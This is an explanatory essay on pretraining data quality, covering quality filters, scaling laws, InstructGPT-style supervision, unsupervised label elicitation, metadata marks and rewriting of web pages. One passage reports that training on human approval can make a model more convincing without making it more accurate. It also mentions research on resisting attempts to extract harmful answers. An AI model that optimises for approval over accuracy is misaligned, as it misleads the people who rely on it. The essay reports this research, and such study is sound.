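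Much less evidence is available for the companies with the strongest models. Earlier papers on GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM did mention quality classifiers, and Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) write in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that this kind of filtering helps to train "most state-of-the-art models". If Karpathy's description of laboratory data is accurate, a great deal of rubbish still gets through.

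### A scaling law with a term for quality

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. The usual version treats all tokens as equally good. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a number $Q$ for quality:

$$L(N,D,Q) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

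The first term is the loss from having too few parameters. The second is the loss from having too little text, or text that is too poor. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited clean text. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. In the simplest case, $Q$ is the fraction of documents without corruption, so $Q=1$ gives the usual law.

Subramanyam and colleagues fitted the formula by training a small model on 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens of C4. They corrupted between 0% and 50% of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. The best fit had $\beta \approx 0.396$ and $\gamma \approx 0.401$. In a similar experiment on translation, they blanked out tokens instead and found that $\beta$ was about 0.250 and $\gamma$ about 0.173.

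Because $\gamma$ is below 1 in both cases, they conclude that the effective amount of text falls more slowly than its quality. This looks like a mistake for language modelling. $D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}$ equals $(D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta})^{\beta}$, so the effective amount of text is $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$, and how fast it falls with quality depends on the ratio $\gamma/\beta$. For language modelling the ratio is almost exactly 1, so corrupting half the documents does about as much harm as deleting them. For translation the ratio is about 0.69, and corrupting half the sentence pairs does as much harm as deleting 38% of them.

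On these figures, a corrupted web document does no harm but contributes nothing, even though half its tokens are still the original ones. It takes as long to train on as a good document, so the most modest argument for filtering is that it avoids wasted compute. The result agrees with what Ru and colleagues found for random tokens.

Corrupted text also does less harm as the total amount of text grows. With the fitted constants, corrupting half the documents raises the loss by about 0.13 at 1 billion tokens but only about 0.05 at 10 billion, which is consistent with Karpathy's remark about noise washing away.

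Subramanyam and colleagues also argue that better text can make up for a smaller model. That may be true, but they trained only one model size for each task, so their experiments can't test it. A single $Q$ for random corruption is also little help in judging text that is fluent but false, or just dull.

### What a quality classifier selects

Nait Saada and colleagues tested the usual explanation of why classifiers work and found it at best half right. According to that explanation, developers want to train on excellent text but don't have enough of it, so they look for web pages that resemble it.

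The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on the web pages that a classifier scored highest, keeping a smaller share of pages each time. Scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the filter helped by making the training data more like the collections used as examples of good text, loss on those collections should have fallen too. For most of them, it fell at first and then rose again. For two, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

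The reason lies in what the classifier learns. Let $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ be the probability of a document among the good examples and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ its probability in the web text. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

and therefore ranks documents by the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that chatty recipe posts make up 4% of the good examples and 8% of the web, and worked physics answers make up 1% and 0.1%. The recipes are four times more common among the good examples, but the physics answers have a ratio of 10 and the recipes only 0.5. A strict filter keeps the physics and throws out the recipes. It selects text that is unlike the ordinary web at least as much as text that is like the good examples.

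Filtering with a classifier filters the good examples too. When Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one of their good collections into ten groups by classifier score, stricter filtering kept lowering the loss on the top group but sharply raised it on the bottom one. The top group was closest in content to the science questions. They also tried picking web pages that matched the good collection as a whole. When that collection was a broad set of instructions and answers, this method gave a lower loss on it than the classifier did, but worse benchmark scores.

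They also report that filtered text can beat the good text, with an accuracy of 53.8% against 50.1%. The "good" text was the top 20% of the web according to one classifier, and the filtered text was the top 1% according to a later one. This seems closer to showing that a strict filter beats a loose one than that filtered web pages beat good books. But Li and colleagues found something similar with curated sources. Adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to weaker web datasets improved their scores, whereas adding them to DCLM-Baseline lowered its score from 31.1 to 29.9.

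It is less clear whether the benchmark gains mean the models are better in general. The best ARC-Easy scores came from filtering with a classifier that used ARC-Easy questions as its examples of good text, so part of the gain may come from choosing text that resembles exams. Li and colleagues' check for leaked questions doesn't rule this out, because a page can resemble an exam without containing any of its questions.

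Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of quality. If one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they shuffled the words in some documents to make the text dirty. It did not hold in general when a quality classifier's grades determined which text counted as clean, and those grades seem to reflect style and subject more than cleanliness. The researchers recommend using small collections of excellent text to decide what to throw away, and relying on the large remainder of the web for variety.

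## The case for supervision: a model of text still has to be told what is wanted

Until about 2019, a company that wanted software to sort film reviews, answer questions and translate German usually had to collect three labelled datasets and train three models. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) showed that much of this work was unnecessary. Both were plain next-token predictors, and people got them to do a task by writing a prompt, an opening text whose natural continuation is the answer. For the film reviews, the prompt might contain three short reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then "The movie wasn't that great" with no label. A model trained on many reviews and verdicts can continue the pattern. GPT-3 still scored below specially trained models on many tests, but a handful of examples now achieved much of what had once taken thousands.

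So pretraining has made labels of this kind largely unnecessary. The case for supervision rests instead on labels that show a model which of many plausible continuations somebody wants.

The question "What is the capital of France?" may be followed by four options on a quiz site, by "What is the capital of Spain?" on a homework sheet, or by a joke about the letter F on a forum. A perfect predictor gives each continuation its share of the probability, so it may not answer the question. Filtering the data doesn't solve this, because all three pages may be clean. Lowering the temperature doesn't either, because it only favours the most common continuation. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues could outplay the people they learned from because every player in the records was trying to win, but people who write web pages have no common aim.

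In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call next-token prediction a "misaligned" objective because predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A larger model is not necessarily better at following instructions that way.

### Forty contractors

Their remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and used their work in three steps. First, contractors wrote good responses to prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers and the rest from the contractors themselves, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to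 train a reward model, a network that gives any response a score $r$. In the usual version of this method, the scores have to fit

$$P(\text{a person prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so a lead of 2 means that people should prefer $A$ about 88% of the time. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, on 31,000 further prompts for which nobody supplied any labels. The reward model did the labelling there, and it can go on scoring new responses for as long as training continues.

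Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 got a prompt with examples of good responses, so careful prompting can replace some of the labelling, but far from all of it. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often (21%, against 41% for GPT-3) on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt.

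People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors it was trained to please, so these figures are stronger evidence than they look. Still, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned the preferences of a small group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, and it lost some ability on others until the researchers mixed pretraining text back into the last training step.

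The InstructGPT researchers also tried the older kind of label by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public datasets for separate language tasks. These models won fewer than 30% of comparisons against a baseline trained only on the contractors' written responses, whereas InstructGPT won 73%. This makes sense given that 45.6% of customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing and only 3.5% asked the model to classify something.

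### How many examples it takes

If fine-tuning mostly determines which kind of writer a model imitates, it should need few examples. *LIMA* (2023), short for "Less Is More for Alignment", is the best-known test of this idea. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. The model gave competitive answers to a wide range of prompts.

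*LIMA*'s thousand examples can't have taught the model much about the world, so it must have learned nearly everything in those answers during pretraining. If the model is a mixture of writers, the examples presumably raised the weight of the kind that answers a question helpfully and then stops. *LIMA* reports that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could still produce a weak response, as one would expect if the other writers were still in the mixture with a lower weight. The paper also notes that good examples take a lot of mental effort to write, so even a dataset this small may take a lot of work.

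### Dirt in a small dataset

Fine-tuning on a dataset this small may well tolerate errors less than pretraining does, because one bad example in a thousand is 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than one bad document among billions. In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) looked for bad data inside examples that had already passed a quality check. Fine-tuning normally counts the loss on every token of a response, but many of those tokens are stock phrases that the model already predicts well. Pang and colleagues treat these tokens as wrongly labelled, in the sense that training marks them as worth learning when they are not.

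To find them, they compare a base model with a reference model that has had some fine-tuning. The score of a token is

$$\text{score} = \text{loss under the base model} - \text{loss under the reference model}$$

A token scores high if fine-tuning helped the model predict it, which means there was something to learn. The program keeps the top 60% of tokens and ignores the loss on the rest. The version that worked better of the two for the Llama models processes the data in five batches and updates the reference model after each.

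A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 50,000 examples, averaged 49.9 on seven benchmarks when it trained on every token and 53.0 when it trained only on the tokens left after cleaning. Dropping 40% of the tokens at random gave 49.4, so the gain depended on which tokens were removed. Cleaning raised the averages of two larger models by 2.5 points and about 1 point. Two thirds of the small model's gain came from two of the seven benchmarks, and its MMLU score fell slightly.

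Pang and colleagues also have a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error} \le \eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{M}}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of tokens with the wrong "worth learning" mark and $M$ is the number of tokens. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. If cleaning leaves a share $\hat r$ of the tokens and lowers the share of wrong marks to $\hat\eta$, it improves the bound when

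$$\eta-\hat\eta \ge \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{M}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat r}}-1\right)$$

If we keep 60% of ten million tokens and $\delta = 0.025$, the right-hand side is only about 0.0003, so almost any reduction in wrong marks would be worth the lost tokens. But this is an upper bound on the error, and a model's actual error can be much lower.

At best, all this only suggests that fine-tuning tolerates bad data less well than pretraining does. The method removes dull tokens rather than false ones, and Pang and colleagues never compare the two stages. They also cite earlier work in which choosing tokens helped pretraining. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarises more direct evidence from research on bad human labels. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can make a model worse, and training on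 human approval can make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Fine-tuning trains the model to give answers like the wrong ones it is shown, whereas pretraining only adds them to its picture of what people write.

### Letting the model label its own examples

If pretraining has already taught the model what a correct or helpful answer looks like, perhaps people only need to name the concept, and the model can label the data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest version of this reply. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that make sense together according to a purely pretrained model.

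Imagine a few thousand proposed solutions to school maths problems, each of which needs the label "true" or "false". The algorithm gives a set of labels the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, $I$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others, which should happen when all the labels follow a single concept that it has learned. On its own, the sum would also reward labelling everything "true", so the second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem "true".

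The program starts by giving random labels to about eight examples. It then picks another example, puts the labelled ones in the prompt and chooses the label to which the model assigns the higher probability. If this creates a contradiction, the program tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score. It accepts the new set of labels if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $d$, it still accepts the set with probability $e^{-d/T}$. The "temperature" $T$ decreases during the search, so the search can escape from a bad start but gradually settles. The program can also return to an example and change its label. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced, or put them in its prompt.

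Wen and colleagues compared the results with those from training on the benchmarks' reference labels or on crowd workers' labels. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters for the maths and 70 billion for the rest.

| Task | Reference labels | Crowd workers' labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a tricky question true? | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
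| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

The last task is there because people are bad at it. Five annotators got about 60% right, so human labels would have held the model back. (Wen and colleagues stress that they have no wish to improve the guessing of anybody's gender.)

Wen and colleagues also started with correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels. The model's labels always worked substantially better. They suspect this is because the model's mistakes fit its understanding of the task. If so, the pattern of errors matters in post-training as well as their number.

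In their most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues used a variant of the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet. The only instruction was to judge which output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant, then did the same with the human labels Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code, where they suspect the human labels were of higher quality. However, the scores came from the reward model of another Anthropic product, Claude 4 Opus, which was presumably trained on human labels itself, so the evaluation probably still depended on human judgement.

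### What labels can add

Wen and colleagues also tested their method on a task designed to make it fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, so the better poem in each pair was always the one containing the word "sun". The model's own labels were no better than guessing, because the general idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Even a perfect model of human writing can't predict what a particular person wants without some evidence from that person. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles for an assistant and check that the model interprets them as intended.

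*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, and requiring its answers to be jointly probable under the pretrained model rules out the contrived ones. The paper calls this step unsupervised but the whole training process semi-supervised.

Later work supports the idea more than the algorithm. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. One of them feeds the model's first guesses back to it as examples and asks again. Combined with consistency checks, this method closed 91–99% of the performance gap between a model without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on reference labels. When the task was to choose the more helpful reply, prompt examples with random labels worked about as well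 as correctly labelled ones, so the examples seem to have conveyed little beyond what the task was.

Some of the original gains may also have come from an extra space at the end of the prompts, which is unusual before a word in the text Llama learned from. Given "The capital of France is", the model continued with "Paris", but with the extra space it continued with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved the results without any training, which leaves less for labels of any kind to add. On the tricky questions, the rule for spotting contradictions relied on knowing which answers shared a reference label, so it may have leaked some information about the correct answers.

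Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the original results with the official code. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Wen and colleagues had at first doubted their own findings and had repeated them several times, once with separate code, so it isn't clear what went wrong. But the simple methods reach similar scores, so the basic finding still holds. On these tasks, a couple of thousand correct labels add little to what a pretrained model can work out by itself.

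When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on reference labels gained about ten percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. This is probably because a large set of labels teaches the model something new instead of just bringing out what it already knows.

Canavan and colleagues then tested these methods under harder conditions, though they did not run Wen and colleagues' algorithm itself. When they added to each maths problem a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no right answer, as about maths.

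In their most practical test, methods had to spot malicious computer commands after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. No method without labels scored above 0.75. A classifier trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on the bigger model, but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Even labels for a very different and much easier task can therefore help. Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had the correct labels. A developer without labels might not notice that a method had learned the wrong concept.

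### Where the labels went

Some human judgement moved into the filters that select pretraining data. Li and colleagues' filter relied partly on instructions with answers, the kind of material made for post-training. Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 chat model grade web pages for educational value and trained their classifier on the grades. The chat model had itself learned from human preferences, so people still shaped the filter indirectly. *Position* (2026), a paper on computer vision, argues that unlabelled images also involve human supervision and that researchers should disclose their sources and their rules for choosing pictures.

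The paid work has also moved from marking answers to designing how they are marked. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on Chinese data companies, describes a shift from simple labelling to tasks, simulated software environments and verifiers. When an expert writes a problem together with its tests, those tests label every answer a model gives to it. Such work needs people who know the subject. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026 to teach and grade models.

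Total spending is hard to find, but the accounts of one large supplier give a lower limit. Mercor, a San Francisco company, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, according to a financial document obtained by the news site The Information and reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). That is roughly $560 million in six months, before counting rivals such as Scale AI and Surge AI. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) puts Mercor's payments at more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors. The two figures are consistent, since the company pays out about two thirds of its revenue and by June was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year. In November, it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence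 for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). He also expects demand for specialised knowledge to keep growing, though he has a commercial interest in that forecast.

Not all this money buys training labels, because Mercor also sells evaluations, and companies can pay for things they don't need. But 虎嗅网 reports that model developers have begun to measure the benefit of each purchase by training with and without the data, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data is messy. If Karpathy is right about the stock tickers, laboratories tolerate much messier text in pretraining.

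## The case for a middle course: marking, rewriting or reordering poor text

When a filter deletes a bad page, it also deletes anything useful on it. The loss could be large. When Mohri and colleagues applied a standard set of rules to a sample of the web, only 13% of the tokens were left, and a quality classifier then removes most of those. The middle position is to keep more of the text but change how the model learns from it. Developers can mark poor text, rewrite it, or train on it first and save the best text for last.

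### What filters lose

Stricter filtering doesn't always help, even when raw text is plentiful. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) applied filters to Common Crawl that discarded between 41% and 93% of the pages, then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on samples of the remaining text, each 40 gigabytes in size. Average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose with strictness and then fell.

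Gao suspects Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people select for it too strongly. The classifier's good examples were pages that Reddit users had linked to, so a strict filter kept whatever superficially resembled those pages. To check this, Gao estimated how much of each sample resembled books. The share held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. The share resembling biomedical abstracts began to fall sooner. Li and colleagues got better results from a pipeline that discarded even more, so how much filtering is too much depends on the classifier.

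Filters also remove some people's writing more than others'. C4 excludes every page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are rough because they rely on a model trained on tweets to identify dialect. Only about 31% of the removed pages were in largely sexual groups of documents, and others were about medicine, law or politics.

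Quality classifiers have a subtler bias. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas. Each effect was small (a doubling of local house prices added about one percentage point), and together the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The classifier also scored articles from unreliable news outlets no lower than articles from reliable ones, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes that filters remove falsehoods.

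These filters are old, but newer measurements show similar problems. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes a quality classifier that removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of the harmful ones, so harmful sentences were more likely than average to survive. Filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that modern open datasets still often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pipelines lose minority dialects and less common languages partly because language detectors are unreliable on them.

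### Marking text instead of deleting it

A mark is a short piece of text placed before a document to indicate what kind of document it is. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, a mark that is right nine times in ten would replace the cues in the text, moving the probability of "Paris" from 0.87 to 0.97 if it indicates a careful writer, or to 0.58 if it indicates a careless one. The model still learns from both kinds of page, and a user can ask for careful writing by starting the prompt with the right mark. But the mark has to track the quality that matters. If GPT-3's quality score is as unrelated to accuracy as it seemed to be for news, using it as the mark would leave the probability at 0.87.

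Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this method, which they call conditional training. A program scored every sentence of the training text, or every line if the text was code, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model then trained on all the text in the usual way. When the researchers used the trained model, they began the prompt with the "good" marker. They tried the method on toxic language, leaked personal information and badly formatted Python code, using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

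Marking cut the average toxicity of the models' writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering also worked well, and did better than marking on code formatting. But on two of the three problems, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method Korbak and colleagues tried, whereas marking reduced it only slightly. The same programs marked the training text and scored the results, so part of the improvement may be specific to those programs.

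Conditional training assumes, as do those who would keep everything, that a model can learn something from bad text. But somebody still has to say which text is bad, as advocates of filtering argue, so the method needs labels. The toxicity detector was trained on nearly two million comments that people had labelled. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) also used it in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*.

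Tianyu Gao (not the Leo Gao of the filtering study) and colleagues marked each page with the web domain it came from, which took no extra work to obtain. For the first 90% of training, every document began with a line such as "en.wikipedia.org". The program counted the loss only on the document itself, so the model didn't have to predict that line. The last 10% was a "cool-down" without the domains, so that the model would also work on ordinary prompts.

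A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. Normal training averaged 55.7 and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Filtering the same data once more raised the average to only 56.0. The marks did not improve the model's perplexity on ordinary text, and Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found gains with four model sizes and three datasets.

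The gain was the same when they replaced each domain with a random string. The labels therefore only had to show which pages came from the same place, not that Wikipedia, for example, is an encyclopedia. This is good evidence that a model can learn by itself how its sources differ, and it fits Allen-Zhu and Li's expectation that domain names would help models to find the text worth learning from. Real addresses are still useful for steering the model's output. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

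### When the mark is missing

A model can come to depend on marks. Without the cool-down, Gao and colleagues' model averaged 50.3 on prompts that had no address, well below a normally trained model. The cool-down fixed this on their benchmarks, but most of those prompts included five worked examples, which give a model plenty of text to infer what is wanted.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied shorter prompts using artificial languages. Each text followed one of 32 grammars, which five marks identified. Half the training texts carried marks, and the rest had blanks in their place. The researchers then tested the models on completing texts without marks. Given the first five tokens, a model trained without marks produced a grammatical text 81% of the time, and a model trained with all five marks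 never did. Given 25 tokens, the two did about equally well (82% and 83%), and a model trained with only three marks reached 88%.

Higuchi and colleagues found that the models trained with marks were worse at working out the grammar from a short text. Presumably they had less practice, since they could often get the answer from the mark. This matters because the argument for keeping everything depends on a model's ability to infer from a few cues who is writing. Half of the training texts had no marks, so leaving marks out some of the time doesn't prevent the problem, though a separate cool-down might.

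The content of the mark also matters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that marking text with its full web address let a model match 100 billion tokens of normal training after 60 billion, while quality scores and topics gave no speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then showed that the quality scores had been too coarse. A score with three levels did not help, but the same score in steps of a tenth worked about as well as the address. Using both together brought no lasting benefit.

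Fan and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu, from which a classifier had already removed everything it rated below 3 out of 5. Their result therefore shows that marks help to sort good text, but it is little evidence of whether marks could replace the filter. Gao and colleagues' gains on C4 and RefinedWeb are more relevant, since those datasets had been cleaned only by rules, but the rules had already removed the worst pages.

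A mark can also serve as a warning. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a program inserts a special token at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of their length. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure avoids continuations that are likely to lead to that token. This steers the model's output, but it does not show whether the warning stops the model from treating the unsafe text as true.

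Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, replaced the warning with a first-person reflection. A classifier flagged 5.5% of their training tokens as harmful. Another model, following a written list of values, then added a reflection, averaging 53 tokens, to each harmful document and to an equal amount of harmless text. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on this text resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than models trained on the untouched text or on text filtered to remove the harmful documents. But the filtered text also lacked the reflections, so the comparison doesn't show that the harmful documents themselves were worth keeping.

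### Rewriting poor pages

Developers can also have a model rewrite a page instead of marking it, then train on the new version. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) introduced this method for whole web datasets. It used fairly small models to paraphrase messy articles, since the page already contains the knowledge and the model only has to improve the wording. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), the method made pretraining more than three times faster. Nvidia and Microsoft have since built on the idea, and Nvidia's dataset *Nemotron-CC* (2024) contains about two trillion rephrased tokens.

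Much of this rewriting starts from good pages and produces more good text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia had previously rephrased only its highest-quality English web pages, and then added 2.1 trillion tokens by rephrasing pages one grade lower. *Recycling the Web* (2025) is closer to an alternative to filtering. Its method, ReWire, takes pages that have passed the rules but would fail the quality classifier, and has a model identify each page's purpose and write a better version.

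In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) compared several ways to use such pages. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens, drawn from a pool of 72 billion cleaned only by rules and deduplication. The scores use DataComp-LM's scale, on which guessing gets 0.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Best 10% of the pool, repeated | 28.6 |
| Best 20% of the pool, repeated less | 27.1 |
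| Best 10%, plus Wikipedia-style rewrites | 28.3 |
| Best 10%, plus ReWire's rewrites by a 70-billion-parameter model | 29.0 |
| Best 10%, plus rewrites by Yu and Xiong's own 1-billion-parameter model | 29.7 |

Adding the next-best pages unchanged made the model worse, which supports filtering. Adding good rewrites made it better, which suggests that text below the cut-off still contains something useful. However, Yu and Xiong kept only the best rewrites, and some of those probably came from pages that were already good.

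A model that rewrites pages can omit or contradict points in the original. To reduce such errors, Yu and Xiong trained their rewriter with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for raising a page's quality score, staying close to the original meaning, preserving the layout and adding no more than a quarter to the length. They checked the key points of 30,000 pages against the rewrites. Their rewriter preserved 95% of the points and omitted up to 92% fewer than models that were only prompted.

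Even a faithful rewriter would preserve the factual mistakes in its source. It would also remove the misspellings and clumsy phrasing that could have helped a model recognize an unreliable writer, so a conspiracy theory might read like an encyclopedia article. A Wikipedia-style rewrite of a page in African American English keeps the facts but loses the dialect, so it doesn't help the groups whose writing the filters remove.

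Rewriting can also let poor text through the filters. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia translated web pages from nine languages into English and then selected the best with quality classifiers. The team noticed only after training had begun that some advertisements and everyday conversations were getting high scores.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, provide the broadest comparison of rewriting instructions. They trained each model on equal parts original pages and rewrites. They conclude that most of the eight established instructions add little to well-chosen web text, because only three matched or beat the 13.8 scored by Li and colleagues' dataset. That seems a little harsh, since the pages they rewrote scored only 11.8 on their own and seven of the eight instructions raised this to between 13.0 and 14.6.

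With the same rewriting model, a new instruction to turn pages into maths word problems with worked solutions scored 15.3, higher than any of the eight. This is perhaps closer to writing new exercises than to cleaning a page, and one of the 12 benchmarks consists of such problems. The rewriter can be small, since one with a billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion. But rewrites probably can't replace ordinary text altogether. *WRAP++* (2026) summarises earlier findings that training only on synthetic text often improves a model's recall of facts but harms its broader abilities.

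### Rough text first, best text last

The third method leaves the pages as they are and reorders them. The model trains on a broad mixture first and on the best material at the end, as in the midtraining stage of Olmo 3. The hope is that the model can learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from rough text, while the last text has the most influence on how it writes. Reordering keeps the rough pages, as the "keep everything" side wants, but aims to limit their influence, which is the filtering side's concern. Somebody still has to grade the pages, and training on the rough ones still uses compute.

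The best evidence on order comes from experiments that changed when pages were marked with their addresses during training, without changing the pages themselves. When Gao and colleagues mixed the 10% of text without addresses evenly through training, the average score was 56.4, compared with 56.7 when that text came last. This favours a final stage without addresses, but a 0.3-point difference is small for single runs.

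Korbak and colleagues found that marking worked less well the later in training it began. On the personal information problem, models trained with marks throughout finished with a leak score of 0.0013. The score was 0.0018 when the marks began halfway through, and higher still when they began in the last tenth. A model that has already learned to write something undesirable seems to need more correction than one that learned from the start to treat it as undesirable.

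Minder and colleagues ran the most careful test of timing. They trained one model with the comments throughout pretraining and another with the comments only in the final stage, using the same tokens for both. The model with early comments followed the list of values better and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had never covered. The advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points for a model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for a larger one trained on 500 billion. Late comments were better at preventing harmful answers when the model was attacked, so the best time depends on what the comments are for. The benefits of early comments also shrank when the fine-tuning examples used in post-training did not match the character in the comments.

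## Does filtering still help when compute is plentiful?

Most of the comparisons so far gave every training set the same compute and drew on so much web text that even a strict filter left plenty. Both conditions favour filtering. A developer with a fixed stock of text and far more compute than it needs will run out of good pages, and can then continue training only by repeating them or adding poor ones.

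Mohri and colleagues took this situation to its limit. They asked how low the loss from a body of text $S$ could go if the cost of training didn't matter:

$$L^*(S) = \min_{N,\,D}\; L(S, N, D)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model reads, counting repeats. The paper's title alludes to "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that methods built on human expertise tend to do worse in the long run than general methods that make better use of more compute.

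### Five filters on a miniature web

University researchers can't train on all of Common Crawl even once, so Mohri and colleagues used a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pool in its place. They applied five filters to the sample, all from the pipeline of Li and colleagues.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None (the raw pool) | 100% | 670 million |
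| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| No heavy repetition within a document | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
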